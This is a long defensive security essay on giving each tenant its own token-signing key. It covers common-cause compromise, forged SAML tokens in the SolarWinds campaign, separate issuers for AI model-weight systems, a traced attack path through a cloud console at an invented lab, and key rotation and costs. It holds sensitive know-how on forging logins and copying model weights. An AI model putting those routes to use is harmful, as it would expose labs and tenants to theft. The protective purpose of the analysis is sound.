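The chance that independent thefts expose all 200 tenants is practically zero in every row, so partitioning keeps this advantage even if the keys are handled somewhat less carefully. But if each key's chance of being stolen doubles, separate keys expose on average twice as many tenants as the shared key would have.

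Partitioning may raise the chance that some key leaks, because staff create, copy and back up more keys and could leave a copy in a script or on a laptop. They may also pay less attention to each key. Microsoft had far fewer than 200 consumer keys and still left one from 2016 in service. If protected hardware is too expensive for 200 keys, the provider may move some into ordinary storage.

The chance of key compromise may fall because 200 keys are too many to manage by hand, so the provider has to automate the work and fewer people handle the keys. It may also fall if each key is on fewer servers and attracts fewer thieves. An operator can judge whether the chance rises or falls in its own system by counting how many people and machines can read each key before and after the change.

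Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend replacing a key within 30 days if several tenants share it, but they accept three months if it serves only one. A provider that takes the longer period exposes fewer tenants when a key is stolen, but the thief can use that key for up to three times as long.

### Adding common-cause compromise

The model so far has assumed that thefts are independent. In practice, a thief who breaks into a signing server may find all 200 keys on it. A common-cause compromise is a single break-in or fault that exposes the keys of several partitions at once. Suppose such an event has a 0.5% chance of happening each year and exposes every key:

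```
c = yearly chance of a common-cause compromise = 0.005

One shared key
  P(thief can reach all n tenants) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)   = 1.495%

A separate key for each tenant
  P(thief can reach all n tenants) = c + (1 − c) × p^n    = 0.5%

Either design
  Expected number exposed          = n × [1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)] = 2.99
```

If the common cause occurs, the thief can reach all 200 tenants under either design. Separate keys therefore reduce the chance of total exposure from about 1.5% to 0.5%, though they would make it practically impossible if there were no common cause.

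Adding more keys doesn't reduce that 0.5%. If the provider gives each tenant a separate key for each of its 10 applications, it has 2,000 keys on the same signing server and the same chance that all of them are compromised. Halving the chance of a common-cause compromise would halve the chance of total exposure.

The example may also overstate the benefit of separate keys, because it assumes they can contain every theft included in the 1% for the shared key. Some of that 1% may come from break-ins at the signing service itself, which would expose 200 keys as easily as one. If intruders always stole keys that way, separate keys on the same service would not limit the damage.

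### Five common causes and how to separate them

**One signing service.** An intruder who controls a service that signs for all 200 tenants can forge tokens for any of them, even if the keys are in hardware that won't release them. Duende Software's *IdentityServer Spaces* describes a feature, still in preview, that gives each tenant an isolated "space" with its own data, but all the spaces share "the same process, code and database infrastructure". To remove this cause, the provider has to run separate signing services on separate machines, each with access only to its own partition's keys.

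Providers commonly encrypt stored signing keys with another key, and tenants may share that key even when their signing keys are separate. Duende's software uses ASP.NET Core Data Protection, a Microsoft tool for encrypting an application's secrets. By default, Duende's Spaces encrypts most data separately for each tenant, but the protection of signing keys stays global, according to Duende Software's *Getting Started With Spaces*. A thief with the encryption keys and a copy of the signing key store could therefore decrypt every tenant's signing key.

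The remedy is to give each partition its own encryption key, kept in a separate key-management service that only that partition's signing service can use. Deriving 200 encryption keys from one master secret isn't enough. In *Purpose hierarchy and multi-tenancy in ASP.NET Core*, Microsoft warns that a tenant who can run arbitrary code on the server could read the master key material and derive any subkey.

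If the same 12 people can change every signing service, an attacker needs only one of their accounts to reach every key. The provider can give sensitive partitions their own administrators and make sure no account has rights both there and elsewhere. It should also check how those administrators log in, because if they all use the company's ordinary single sign-on, anyone who steals the key that signs those logins can forge one for any administrator and use it to take the other keys.

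Partitioned keys can still be stolen together if every partition shares one deployment pipeline, the automated system that builds software and installs it on servers. Whoever controls the pipeline can make every signing service run code that copies out its keys. Separate pipelines with different credentials and approvers remove that route, but they don't help if both install the same tampered component from a supplier. Many organisations installed such a component in 2020, in an update that carried the supplier's genuine signature. Updating the sensitive partition a few weeks after the rest may give somebody time to notice the tampering, but it also delays security fixes.

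A single backup of all the partitions can expose them all at once, because a backup usually has to include everything needed to restore the service, which is also what a thief needs. Duende Software's *Signing Key Management And Rotation In IdentityServer* tells customers to back up signing keys together with the Data Protection keys that encrypt them, because neither can restore the service without the other. It also tells them to plan for access to whatever protects those encryption keys. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend encrypting backup copies with a key held in tamper-evident hardware. To keep the partitions separate, the provider needs to back up each one separately, encrypt each backup under a different hardware-held key, and authorise different people to restore each one.

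Removing one shared cause of total exposure leaves the others in place. If five such causes each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of total exposure, giving every tenant a separate signing service reduces that chance from 0.5% to 0.4%. The real reduction may be smaller, because an attacker who can't use the signing service can try the backup instead.

The provider could instead divide the tenants into 10 groups of 20 and separate all five things between groups. If each group has its own 0.5% chance of a common-cause compromise, the chance that a thief takes at least one whole group in a year rises to about 4.9% (1 − 0.995^10). The expected number of exposed tenants remains 2.99, but each common-cause compromise now exposes 20 tenants, and a thief would have to compromise all 10 groups separately to reach all 200. The provider would also have to staff, patch and watch 10 installations.

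### Forged assertions in the SolarWinds campaign

The SolarWinds campaign, which the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, is an example of separate keys with weak protection. Organisations that ran their own federation servers already had their own signing keys, but in some victims' tenants Microsoft found SAML assertions that looked forged and were signed with the customers' own certificates.

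The intruders had to steal signing keys from each victim separately, because the tampered update didn't give them the keys. According to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), they took a victim's signing certificate by using high privileges they had gained in its Active Directory, the system that manages a Windows network's accounts. CISA also found that they had not pursued every organisation that installed the backdoor.

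With separate keys, a certificate stolen from one organisation gave the intruders no access to another's email, whereas one Microsoft consumer key in 2023 could open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online. Yet separate keys did not keep the number of victims small. Route Fifty's *At least 1,000 engineers worked on supply chain hack, tech exec says* (2021) reported that the campaign affected nine federal agencies and 100 private companies. The figure of 1,000 engineers is an estimate for the whole campaign that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave a Senate committee. It doesn't measure the effort needed to steal one key, but it suggests that an attacker with enough staff can repeat a theft.

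Most of these intrusions didn't involve forged assertions. In written answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (*Questions for the Record*, 2021), Smith said that the intruders used them to access Office 365 in "only 15 percent" of the attacks Microsoft saw, and compromised identities in other ways in the rest. *Microsoft testifies before Congress about the SolarWinds hack as rivals shift blame* (Earls, 2021) reports that Microsoft had notified 60 customers that they were compromised. If the 15% applies to those customers, which Smith's answer doesn't establish, the intruders forged assertions against about nine of them.

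Smith had a reason to play the technique down, since senators were asking why Microsoft hadn't warned customers about it after the security company CyberArk published it in 2017. His main point is still sound, because the intruders could forge assertions only after gaining an administrator's powers in the victim's network, which gave them other options.

*Forge Web Credentials*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attack techniques, explains that an intruder with enough permissions doesn't need to steal a key, because he can set up a new trust with his own federation server and sign with his own certificate. CISA believed that intruders did this in an incident it handled. They also added credentials to existing applications in victims' Microsoft cloud tenants. Partitioning a victim's signing keys would not have stopped anyone with administrator permissions from adding another trusted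 key.

Separate but weakly guarded keys therefore limited each theft to one organisation but did not make any theft hard. In the model, each key has a high chance of being stolen, and each theft causes a small loss. A provider can cite this case as evidence that its partitions contain thefts only if those partitions are as independent as the victims were. The victims had their own administrators, servers and backups, while 200 tenants on one installation may share all of these.

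### Duende's 200-tenant comparison

Abuhakmeh, in his post for Duende, compares the same two designs. He writes that if an attacker steals the key of one of 200 tenants, "the other 199 tenants are unaffected", whereas the theft of a shared key affects all 200.

 This holds if the attacker has only that key and relying parties reject it elsewhere.

The comparison starts after the theft has happened, so it leaves out how often thefts occur. In the model, a theft exposes 200 tenants with a shared key and one tenant with separate keys, but thefts are 200 times as frequent with separate keys. Several of Abuhakmeh's other claims also change if the thief got in through something the tenants share:

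| Claim for separate keys | If the thief took one key alone | If the thief took over the shared signing service |
|---|---|---|
| The tenants' keys are mathematically unrelated | True | True, but the thief has all of them |
| One tenant is affected | True | All 200 are |
| The provider replaces one tenant's tokens | True | It replaces every tenant's |
| The provider notifies one tenant | True, once it knows how the thief got the key | It notifies all 200 |
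| Recovery takes minutes to hours | Plausible | Unlikely, because the provider must secure the service before it can trust new keys |

Abuhakmeh acknowledges that infrastructure break-ins and application bugs need other controls. The actor-token flaw in Microsoft's directory interface was one such bug, and it could have let an attacker cross between tenants without stealing any key.

The provider may not know at first which column of the table applies. A forged token in Birchwood's name shows that somebody can sign as Birchwood, but the thief may have found one stray backup or control the server that signs for everyone. Until the provider finds out, it can't safely tell the other 199 tenants they are unaffected. Microsoft has never publicly established how the 2016 key left its control, and a provider in the same position might have to replace all 200 keys.

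## A dedicated key for systems that can reach model weights

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids this cost and needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The developer can no longer restrict or monitor how the thief uses the model.

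After the Storm-0558 intrusion, Microsoft could shut the intruders out by revoking the stolen signing key, but revoking a key after model weights are stolen does nothing about the thief's copy. An AI lab therefore has good reason to give the systems that store or load its weights their own issuer and token-signing key. If those systems accept no other key, a forged corporate login token won't give access to them.

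Few people need this second login. RAND suggests that a lab that wants to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. A lab with 3,000 employees would move between 100 and 170 of them to the new issuer, depending on how much these groups overlap.

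### Four designs

The cheapest design is a second tenant at the lab's existing hosted identity provider. The second tenant has its own administrators and user list, so an attacker who takes over an administrator account in the corporate tenant doesn't automatically control the second one. But a second tenant helps against a stolen signing key only if the provider uses different keys for each tenant, which the lab should check by comparing the two tenants' published keys.

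The second design uses a provider that signs with a separate key for each tenant, so the weight systems reject tokens forged with the corporate tenant's key. Duende Software argues that unusual activity is also much easier to detect when each tenant has its own key. With only about 100 users, a login at 3 a.m. would stand out. But the provider's signing service can still produce a valid login to the weight systems for anyone. At the level that includes the caps above, RAND wants no third-party service to have access to the weights. RAND doesn't apply that rule to identity providers, but a strict reader could.

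The lab can avoid relying on the provider by running its own issuer for the weight environment alone, with the signing key in a hardware security module inside that environment. This also works on a network with no internet connection. But the lab then has to patch, monitor and back up a system that few engineers know well, and a mistake there could be worse than the risk of relying on the provider. RAND advises labs at its two lowest security levels to use existing authentication products unmodified, because their own changes are more likely to add flaws than remove them. From the third level up, it considers custom work justified if the lab builds on well-established software.

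In the fourth design, the weight systems check a hardware device that each researcher carries, and no identity provider is involved. NIST calls this direct authentication, in contrast to federation, where the relying party relies on the identity provider's statement. With a hardware security key, it works like this:

1. Security staff watch the researcher register her device with the weight system. The device creates a key pair, keeps the private key and hands over the public key.
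2. At each login, the weight system sends the device a random number.
3. The researcher touches the device, which signs the number together with the system's address.
4. The weight system checks the signature with the public key it stored at registration.

An attacker who steals the corporate signing key can't complete step 3. If he steals a device, he can impersonate only its owner, and he may need the owner's PIN too. He could instead add his own public key to the list of registered devices, so the lab must protect that list as carefully as a signing key.

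Labs that adopt this design often end up running an issuer again. Registering every device with the storage system, the cluster and each research tool is tedious, so engineers may build one gateway that checks the device and then issues short-lived tokens for everything behind it. Someone who steals the gateway's signing key can then forge logins without any device, whether the gateway issues tokens or certificates.

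The table compares the designs for a lab of 3,000 people. The staffing figures are rough assumptions and exclude the initial setup.

| Design | Can a thief with the corporate signing key forge a weight login? | Who else could create one | Staff time | What could lock researchers out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second tenant, shared key | Yes | The provider | A few hours a month | An outage at the provider |
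| Second tenant, own key | No | The provider | A few hours a month | An outage at the provider |
| Issuer run by the lab | No | The issuer's administrators | Two full-time engineers | A failure of the issuer or its hardware module |
| Hardware devices checked by the weight systems | No | Anyone who can edit the list of devices | Half an engineer | Loss of a researcher's devices |

Two engineers are a small expense for a lab that already meets RAND's third level, which recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger. For this lab, that means 150 people. Two engineers would be a much heavier expense for a 40-person start-up, and a hosted tenant with its own key may suit it better.

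The risk of lockout with hardware devices is modest if everyone registers two. If 100 researchers have two devices each and each device has a 3% chance of being lost in a year, the lab replaces about six a year. If the losses are independent, one of the 100 researchers will lose both devices in the same year about once every 11 years. The risk is higher for researchers who keep both devices in the same bag.

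A lab can also combine the designs. Its own issuer could handle routine logins, while the storage system requires a registered device before anyone copies weights. A thief would then need both the weight issuer's key and a researcher's device. This seems worth the extra work for a lab that expects attacks by foreign intelligence services.

### What RAND and the SL5 Task Force recommend

RAND based its recommendations partly on interviews with 32 experts. It defines five security levels by the attackers a lab could probably stop, and describes its lists as benchmarks, not a standard. These are the measures that bear most directly on logins:

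| Level | Attackers | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Single sign-on, multifactor authentication and a standard identity provider |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | A hardware security key for each sensitive action, or again after about 60 seconds; weight decryption keys that require authentication |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | The caps on people; two approvers for changes to sensitive code; access that expires; two independent security layers |
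| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | A delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the weight interface code take effect; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those agencies | No way to recover a lost key; eight independent layers |

RAND's detailed benchmarks do not include a separate issuer or token-signing key for systems that can reach model weights. The report does describe, though, how an attacker who compromises a credentials authority can produce their own credentials, and it gives the forged Microsoft tokens in the SolarWinds campaign as an example.

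RAND's SL3 rule on independent layers comes closest to requiring a dedicated key. Under this rule, each layer should hold even if all the others fail completely. If a network gateway and the weight storage both check logins against the corporate issuer, one stolen signing key defeats both. The need for a dedicated key is an inference from the rule, and a lab could also comply by other means, such as a physically isolated network.

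The SL2 requirement for hardware security keys doesn't specify which system should check them. If the corporate identity provider checks them, they stop phishing but not token forgery, because an attacker who forges a token never has to log in. The requirement protects against a stolen signing key only if the systems that can reach the weights check the hardware keys themselves.

Limits on output have a similar weakness when the lab sets them per person. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each take out 1 GB a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. A thief with the signing key can pose as all 50 and take 50 GB a month. Copying 1 TB of weights would then take 20 months, but RAND advises labs to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller, and 100 GB would take only two months. A limit on total output avoids this problem because it applies no matter whose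 account is used. RAND's example is less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, which is under 10 GB for a 1 TB model.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the highest security level, SL5, would require. It is a preliminary draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from frontier labs and wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft puts model development on a network with no outside connections and keeps the weights in isolated "Weight Enclaves" within it. At least two people must authorise operations on the weights, and one of them must be a specially vetted custodian.

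The draft's only identification and authentication control requires AI accelerators, the chips that run models, to prove their identity with keys built into the hardware. It has no such control for the identity provider that people use. But the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare and leaves most others to existing government baselines, so the omission isn't advice against a dedicated key. The network design seems to require separate authentication anyway. If the network has no outside connections, its systems can't contact a hosted identity provider, so the lab would need its own issuer or direct authentication inside the network.

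Algorithmic insights, the research ideas behind a model, are also worth stealing. A later RAND report extends the five levels to these insights and lists 44 ways to attack them. The insights are more widely distributed than weights and harder to protect. Many are probably in documents, chats and code that staff open with corporate logins, so a key for the weight environment alone would leave them exposed.

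### What labs have published

No lab appears to have announced a dedicated issuer or token-signing key for systems that can reach model weights. This is weak evidence about what labs do, because RAND advises labs at SL4 to treat important details of their weight security as sensitive.

OpenAI has published the most about its identity provider. In a 2024 post, it described research environments built on Microsoft Azure, with Entra ID as the "identity foundation". Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* adds that OpenAI used Entra ID to authenticate users and detect anomalies, and separated its networks. In another post, OpenAI wrote that researchers need weights on this infrastructure to train models, and that attackers could target credentials for it.

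If OpenAI still uses Entra with Microsoft's default shared keys and has no separate check at the weights, someone who stole one of those keys might be able to forge a researcher's login. This is an inference from an old post, and OpenAI may have changed the design since.

More recent information is less specific. An OpenAI job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, describes one team that builds the identity systems protecting model weights, customer data and critical systems on several clouds. One team could run several issuers, so we can't tell from this whether weights have their own. In 2026 the trade news site SecurityBrief Asia reported that OpenAI uses YubiKeys, a brand of hardware security key, to protect employees and infrastructure from phishing. It didn't report whether the weight systems check YubiKeys directly. The identity software company Ory names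 OpenAI as a customer, but its software protects the login system for OpenAI's users, not access to weights.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to model weights, a list of approved programs for employees' devices, and limits on how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights. The data limits would slow a thief with a forged login as much as any other thief. Two-party authorisation would stop the thief only if they couldn't also forge the second person's approval.

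Anthropic designed these controls mainly against sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. The security standard that applied under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, also from May 2025, did not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Someone who steals the corporate signing key is not an insider, but they can forge an insider's token, and a weight system that trusts corporate tokens will accept it. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

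### Tracing the ways back in

Even if the weight systems reject every corporate token, a thief may use one to enter another system that controls the weight systems. In the example below, an invented lab called Heronway keeps the weights of three models in one storage system. The paths are inferences from how such systems generally work and don't describe any real lab's design.

Heronway has a corporate issuer for email, chat, code and most other applications, and a weight issuer for the storage system and the server cluster that runs the models. Someone has stolen the corporate issuer's signing key.

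| Path | What the thief tries | Heronway's arrangement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation | Signs in to the weight issuer with a corporate account | The weight issuer offers no such option | Closed |
| Token exchange | Trades a forged corporate token for a genuine weight token | The weight issuer refuses corporate tokens | Closed |
| Group synchronisation | Adds an accomplice to the "weight users" group in the corporate directory | The weight issuer keeps its own list of users | Closed |
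| Account recovery | Opens a researcher's mailbox and uses a password-reset link | Researchers must replace lost credentials in person | Closed |
| Build and deployment | Changes code that the weight servers will run | Two engineers must sign each change with devices that the weight servers check | Closed |
| Cloud administration console | Signs in as an administrator of the cloud account that contains the storage | The console accepts corporate logins | Open |
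| Cluster logins | Opens a command line on a server with weights in its memory | The cluster accepts only the weight issuer | Closed |

Access through the console bypasses the protections in the other six rows. The thief forges a corporate token for a cloud administrator, signs in to the console, and gives an account he controls permission to read the weight storage. If the same console also manages the decryption keys, he gives that account permission to use them too. He can then copy all three models, as he could when Heronway had a single issuer, without presenting a token to the weight issuer.

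Heronway can close this path by moving the weights to a separate cloud account whose administrators sign in only with weight credentials. It could also keep the decryption keys in a system that the console doesn't control, so the thief gets only encrypted files. However, an administrator might still be able to tamper with the servers that decrypt the weights.

The build path is the easiest to misjudge. RAND recommends requiring two engineers to approve each change, but if the code repository accepts corporate tokens, the thief can write a change as one engineer and approve it as another. Heronway avoids this because its servers check signatures from the engineers' own devices. RAND's 24-hour delay would also help, since it gives engineers time to notice a change that nobody on the team made.

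Groups and roles need similar care. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends restricting access to weights according to people's roles and privileges. If the weight systems synchronise those roles from the corporate directory, an attacker who controls the directory decides who has them. The attacker may still need an accomplice who can log in to the weight issuer, unless synchronisation also creates new accounts.

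A lab can search for such paths by starting with the stolen key and working outwards:

```
reached = every system that accepts the corporate key
repeat:
    add every system that someone in control of a reached
    system could log in to, reconfigure, or supply with
    code, accounts or credentials
until nothing new is added

the weights are exposed if their storage, or any server
that loads them, is in reached
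```

At Heronway, the console turns up in the first step and the storage in the second. Longer chains are easier to miss, such as a forged login to a backup service that might give access to a saved password for the cluster.

All seven paths have to be closed at once. If each has an independent 90% chance of being closed, the chance that all seven are closed is 0.9^7, or about 48%. At 99% each, it is about 93%. A lab should therefore remove as many connections as it can before it tries to secure the rest.

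The forged-token tests described earlier won't reveal these paths, because the weight systems correctly reject the corporate key. It would be better to let an outside team forge corporate tokens for test accounts with realistic permissions, then have it try to retrieve a dummy file stored beside the weights. At SL3, RAND already recommends giving an elite external team employee credentials and having it focus on the weight interface and its authentication system.

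### People and agents that need both environments

Researchers who work with weights also need email and shared documents, so they need two accounts. Neither account should be able to recover or approve anything in the other. The laptop can still connect them. If the company manages its laptops through a console that accepts corporate logins, a thief with a stolen login could use the console to install software on a researcher's machine, wait until she logs in to the weight environment, and act through her session. Her hardware key doesn't prevent this, because the thief uses a session she opened herself.

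A separate workstation for weight work, managed from inside the weight environment, closes that path. It's inconvenient, and researchers may start moving files between the two machines on USB sticks. A lab can reduce the inconvenience by keeping most work outside that environment. Many researchers only need to send text to a model and read its answers, which they can do through a narrow interface without access to the weights.

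Automated jobs can't tap a hardware security key, so they need a different kind of credential. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Identity and Access Management Whitepaper* (2026) describes multifactor logins for people and mutual TLS for software, where two programs identify themselves to each other with certificates. An environment that holds model weights also needs its own certificate authority. If the corporate authority can issue identities for weight servers, anyone who has its signing key can reach the weights, just as they could with a shared token-signing key.

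A job that needs both environments should run as two programs, because anyone who took control of a single agent with credentials for both could move between them. Suppose an AI agent at Heronway uses documents on the corporate network to plan experiments that must run on a model inside the weight environment. The agent writes each request to a queue, with no token attached. A second program inside the weight environment collects the request using its own weight credential, checks that it is one of a few permitted types, runs it and returns a short result.

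Splitting the job doesn't help if the inner program executes free-form instructions. A thief with a forged corporate login could then put "copy the weights to this address" in the queue, and the program would do it with its own genuine credential. The inner program should therefore accept experiment settings but not commands, and its credential should not allow it to copy weights.

Thiergart and colleagues propose a similar separation for automated AI research. Models may write and run experiments in confined environments on the wider isolated network, but not inside the Weight Enclaves, which run only tested and signed code. The draft NIST guidance on tokens doesn't yet settle how to handle agents' credentials, and the consultancy KPMG says separate guidance for AI agents is still to come.

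### Emergency access

If the weight issuer fails, the models may keep running for a while because the servers already have the weights in memory. But servers that restart can't load them again, and engineers can't log in to fix the fault. Making the weight systems trust the corporate issuer until the repair is finished is tempting but risky, because a thief with the corporate key could cause the outage himself and wait for someone to make the change.

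Experts told RAND that even systems with several layers of defence may give certain staff emergency "break glass" access, sometimes to all the relevant encryption keys. RAND is particularly concerned about this access because it bypasses many other protections.

A safer arrangement uses two hardware devices kept in separate safes controlled by different people. Systems that can reach the weights check the devices directly and admit someone only when both are present, so emergency access works even when both issuers are down, and a forged token can't grant it. Each use should alert people outside the team that requested access. Staff should test the devices twice a year to find failures before an emergency.

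At SL5, RAND rules out this arrangement too. It wants no alternative route to the weights and no way to recover a lost key, even if the lab loses the data forever. A lab at that level could reduce the risk of permanent loss by registering several custodians, each with their own devices, or by keeping a second copy of the weights at another protected site under different keys. However, the second copy would give thieves another target.

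## Running many keys and responding when one is stolen

An identity provider that gives each of its 200 tenants its own signing key has to create, store and publish all 200 keys, then replace them and destroy the old ones every few months. Software can do most of this work. A mistake can lock customers out or leave an old key working, and both have happened at Microsoft.

### The life of a key

Galluzzo and Regenscheid give rules for each stage of a signing key's life. The table adds an example of what can go wrong at each stage.

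| Stage | Work for each key | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Generate the key pair in a cryptographic module that has passed US government validation | An engineer generates it on a laptop |
| Store | Isolate the private key, limit who and what can use it, and encrypt any backup | The backup has weaker protection than the original |
| Publish | Add the public key, its identifier and its algorithm to the partition's key set | Someone adds it to a set that other partitions load |
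| Replace | Publish the next key early, switch signing to it, then withdraw the old one | The provider withdraws the old key while applications still need it |
| Retire | Destroy every copy of the private key, including backups and archives | A copy survives in an old backup |

They also recommend an inventory of each key's type, purpose, location and expected lifetime. With 200 keys, I would add a named owner and the date of each step, as in this invented record:

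```
Key identifier        birchwood-2026-q4
Partition             Birchwood, production
Signs                 Identity tokens for employees
Owner                 Identity operations team
Private key           Hardware module A; encrypted backup in safe 2
Key set               https://login.example.com/birchwood/keys
Added to key set      24 September 2026
Signs from            1 October 2026
Signs until           31 December 2026
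Removed from key set
Rejection confirmed
Destroyed
```

If the signing period ends and the next line is still empty, the owner should get an alert. Microsoft had planned to retire its 2016 consumer key in March 2021, so this rule would have alerted the owner two years before the earliest known forgeries. People tend to skip the last three lines because logins keep working without them. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo's advice on protecting identity tokens starts with signing keys and includes destroying them once they are out of use.

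### How often each key needs replacing

Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend a maximum period for which a key may sign tokens:

| Arrangement | Maximum period |
|---|---|
| A cloud provider's tenants share keys | 30 days |
| Each of a cloud provider's tenants has its own keys and key-management service | 3 months |
| An organisation runs the service on its own premises with unique keys | 1 year |

These are draft values, and NIST asked reviewers to comment on them. For the example service, they lead to the following number of replacements:

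| Design | Keys | Period | Replacements a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared key | 1 | 30 days | 12 |
| A key for each tenant | 200 | 3 months | 800 |
| A key for each tenant in each of three environments | 600 | 3 months | 2,400 |
| A key for each tenant, but one key-management service for all | 200 | 30 days | 2,400 |
| The same in three environments | 600 | 30 days | 7,200 |

The last two rows use a strict reading of the draft, because tenants that share a key-management service don't fit its three-month category. The Cyber Safety Review Board suggests monthly replacement as an example for all cloud providers, which would give the same totals.

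The designs with 600 keys give every tenant its own staging and development keys. If all tenants share one staging key and one development key, the provider has 202 keys and makes 808 replacements a year.

Replacing keys more often limits how long a stolen key is useful. If a thief copies a key at a random moment and nobody notices, he can use it for an average of 15 days with monthly replacement, or about 45 days with quarterly replacement. He gains much more if he can also copy the next key.

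### Why the work needs automation

When staff handle keys by hand, Galluzzo and Regenscheid want at least two people involved. If two people each spend an hour on every replacement, one shared key replaced 12 times a year takes 24 hours. Replacing each tenant key four times a year takes 1,600 hours for 200 keys, about one full-time job, and 4,800 hours for 600.

Mistakes in replacing keys can also lock users out. Suppose this happens in one replacement in 500. With a shared key, all 200 tenants would be locked out about once in 42 years. With 200 keys replaced quarterly, one tenant would be locked out 1.6 times a year. That is an average of 4.8 tenants locked out each year with the shared key and 1.6 with separate keys. As with thefts, partitioning makes failures more frequent but smaller.

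An outage led Microsoft to stop replacing its consumer keys by hand in 2021, but the Board doesn't name the outage or explain what went wrong. The Board criticised Microsoft for stopping and for failing to prioritise an automated system. The decision to stop is easy to understand, though, because users notice a failed replacement within minutes, while an old key causes no visible trouble until someone uses it to forge a token.

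Automated key removal can also cause outages. On 15 March 2021, users around the world couldn't log in to Microsoft Teams, Office and other services that relied on Azure Active Directory, the company's enterprise identity system. Turscak (2021) passed on Microsoft's preliminary explanation in *Notification*, a thread on the company's support forum. An automated system regularly removed keys that were no longer in use. Engineers had marked one key "retain" because a complicated migration between clouds still depended on it, but a bug made the system ignore the mark and remove the key. This doesn't match the outage the Board describes, because the fault was in an automated process.

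Microsoft's published key information changed at 19:00 UTC. As applications fetched the new version, they stopped trusting tokens signed with the missing key. Microsoft restored the old version at 21:05, but had to force some storage systems to refresh because they were still using saved copies of the faulty one. It declared the problem over at 09:25 the next day. The outage probably affected other companies' customers too. Snowflake's *Multiple AZURE Regions* (2021) records that people couldn't connect to the data company's service through its Active Directory connector from 19:15 UTC that day until 10:43 UTC the next.

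Microsoft had already added protections for publishing a new key, but those for removing one weren't due until mid-year. Its backup login system didn't help because it could issue tokens but couldn't help applications check them. An operator who automates key replacement should therefore build and test the removal step especially carefully. Before removing a key, the software should check whether the provider has signed anything with it recently, and it should be able to restore the public key within minutes.

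Partitions make this safer, because the provider can remove old keys for ten tenants, watch for failed logins for a day, and then continue with the rest. A normal replacement needs enough overlap for every relying party to learn the new key and for the last old token to expire:

```
C = longest time a relying party keeps a saved key set = 24 hours
L = longest lifetime of a token                        = 1 hour
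T = time when signing switches to the new key

Publish the new key                       by T − C
Remove the old key from the key set       at T + L
Every relying party has dropped it        by T + L + C
```

The whole replacement takes 49 hours with these values. If one relying party refreshes its copy only once a week, C is 168 hours and the replacement takes about two weeks.

Microsoft announced in September 2024 that it had moved its consumer and enterprise token-signing keys into hardware-protected storage with automatic replacement. Operators who run their own software may have to build automatic replacement themselves. Keycloak's developers were still reviewing code for it in February 2026. Łaskawiec points out that operators can script key replacement through Keycloak's programming interfaces, but an operator with 200 realms would have to maintain a script that can lock out any of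 them.

### Hardware, fees and requests

Vendors' limits and prices differ and change often, so the figures here are assumptions that operators should replace with their own supplier's. Suppose each of the 200 tenants has 500 users, and each user gets one token an hour for each of 10 applications. The service then signs 1,000,000 tokens an hour, or about 278 a second, whether it uses one key or 200.

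Storage is more likely than signing speed to be the limit. Suppose a hardware security module holds 1,000 keys. Each partition needs room for both the old and new keys during a replacement, so 200 tenant keys take up to 400 places and fit in one module. Six hundred keys take up to 1,200 places and need two modules, and 2,000 keys, one for each combination of tenant and application, need at least four. The operator also needs spare modules in case one fails. The Board accepts that traditional hardware modules may not be practical at some scales, but still wants providers to isolate stored keys and release them as little as possible.

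Assume a cloud key service charges $1 a month for each key and 10 cents for every 10,000 signatures. Over 250 working days of eight hours, the service signs 2 billion tokens:

| Design | Key fees a year | Signing fees a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 shared key | $12 | $20,000 |
| 200 keys | $2,400 | $20,000 |
| 600 keys | $7,200 | $20,000 |
| 2,000 keys | $24,000 | $20,000 |

At these prices, even 2,000 keys cost less than a quarter of an engineer's salary. Dedicated hardware, which protects against a break-in at a shared module, is much more expensive. If a module costs $1,000 a month and each tenant has two in case one fails, 200 tenants cost $4.8 million a year. Putting those tenants in ten groups of 20, with two modules per group, reduces the cost to $240,000.

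Fetching key sets puts little load on the provider. If each of the 10 applications runs on 20 servers, and each server fetches all 200 tenants' key sets once a day, the provider gets 40,000 requests a day, or about one every two seconds. The load can jump if applications fetch a key set whenever they see an unknown key identifier, because an attacker can send thousands of tokens with invented identifiers. Limiting each server to one extra fetch per issuer every five minutes caps the extra load at about 133 requests a second.

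SAML customers who install certificates by hand can cost more than any of this, and the effect of partitioning depends on who runs the application:

| SAML application | One shared key, replaced monthly | Tenant keys, replaced quarterly |
|---|---|---|
| One application that serves all 200 tenants | 12 installations a year | 800 installations a year |
| 50 applications, each run by a different customer | 600 installations a year | 200 installations a year |

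In the first row, the company that runs the application needs software to load the certificates, because nobody will reliably install 800 by hand. The second row is easier with tenant keys, since each customer has fewer certificates to install and can choose its own date. Many operators leave these certificates in place for years. The provider should record each one as an exception, with an end date and the name of a person at the customer who can replace it.

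### Moving from one shared key to many

A provider with one shared key can't simply create 200 new ones and switch, because every application trusts the old issuer and its key. It can move tenants in batches, starting with a test tenant:

1. Complete the inventory of relying parties, and agree on a date when each will stop accepting the old key.
2. Create the tenant's issuer, key and key set, and add the issuer to the settings of every application the tenant uses.
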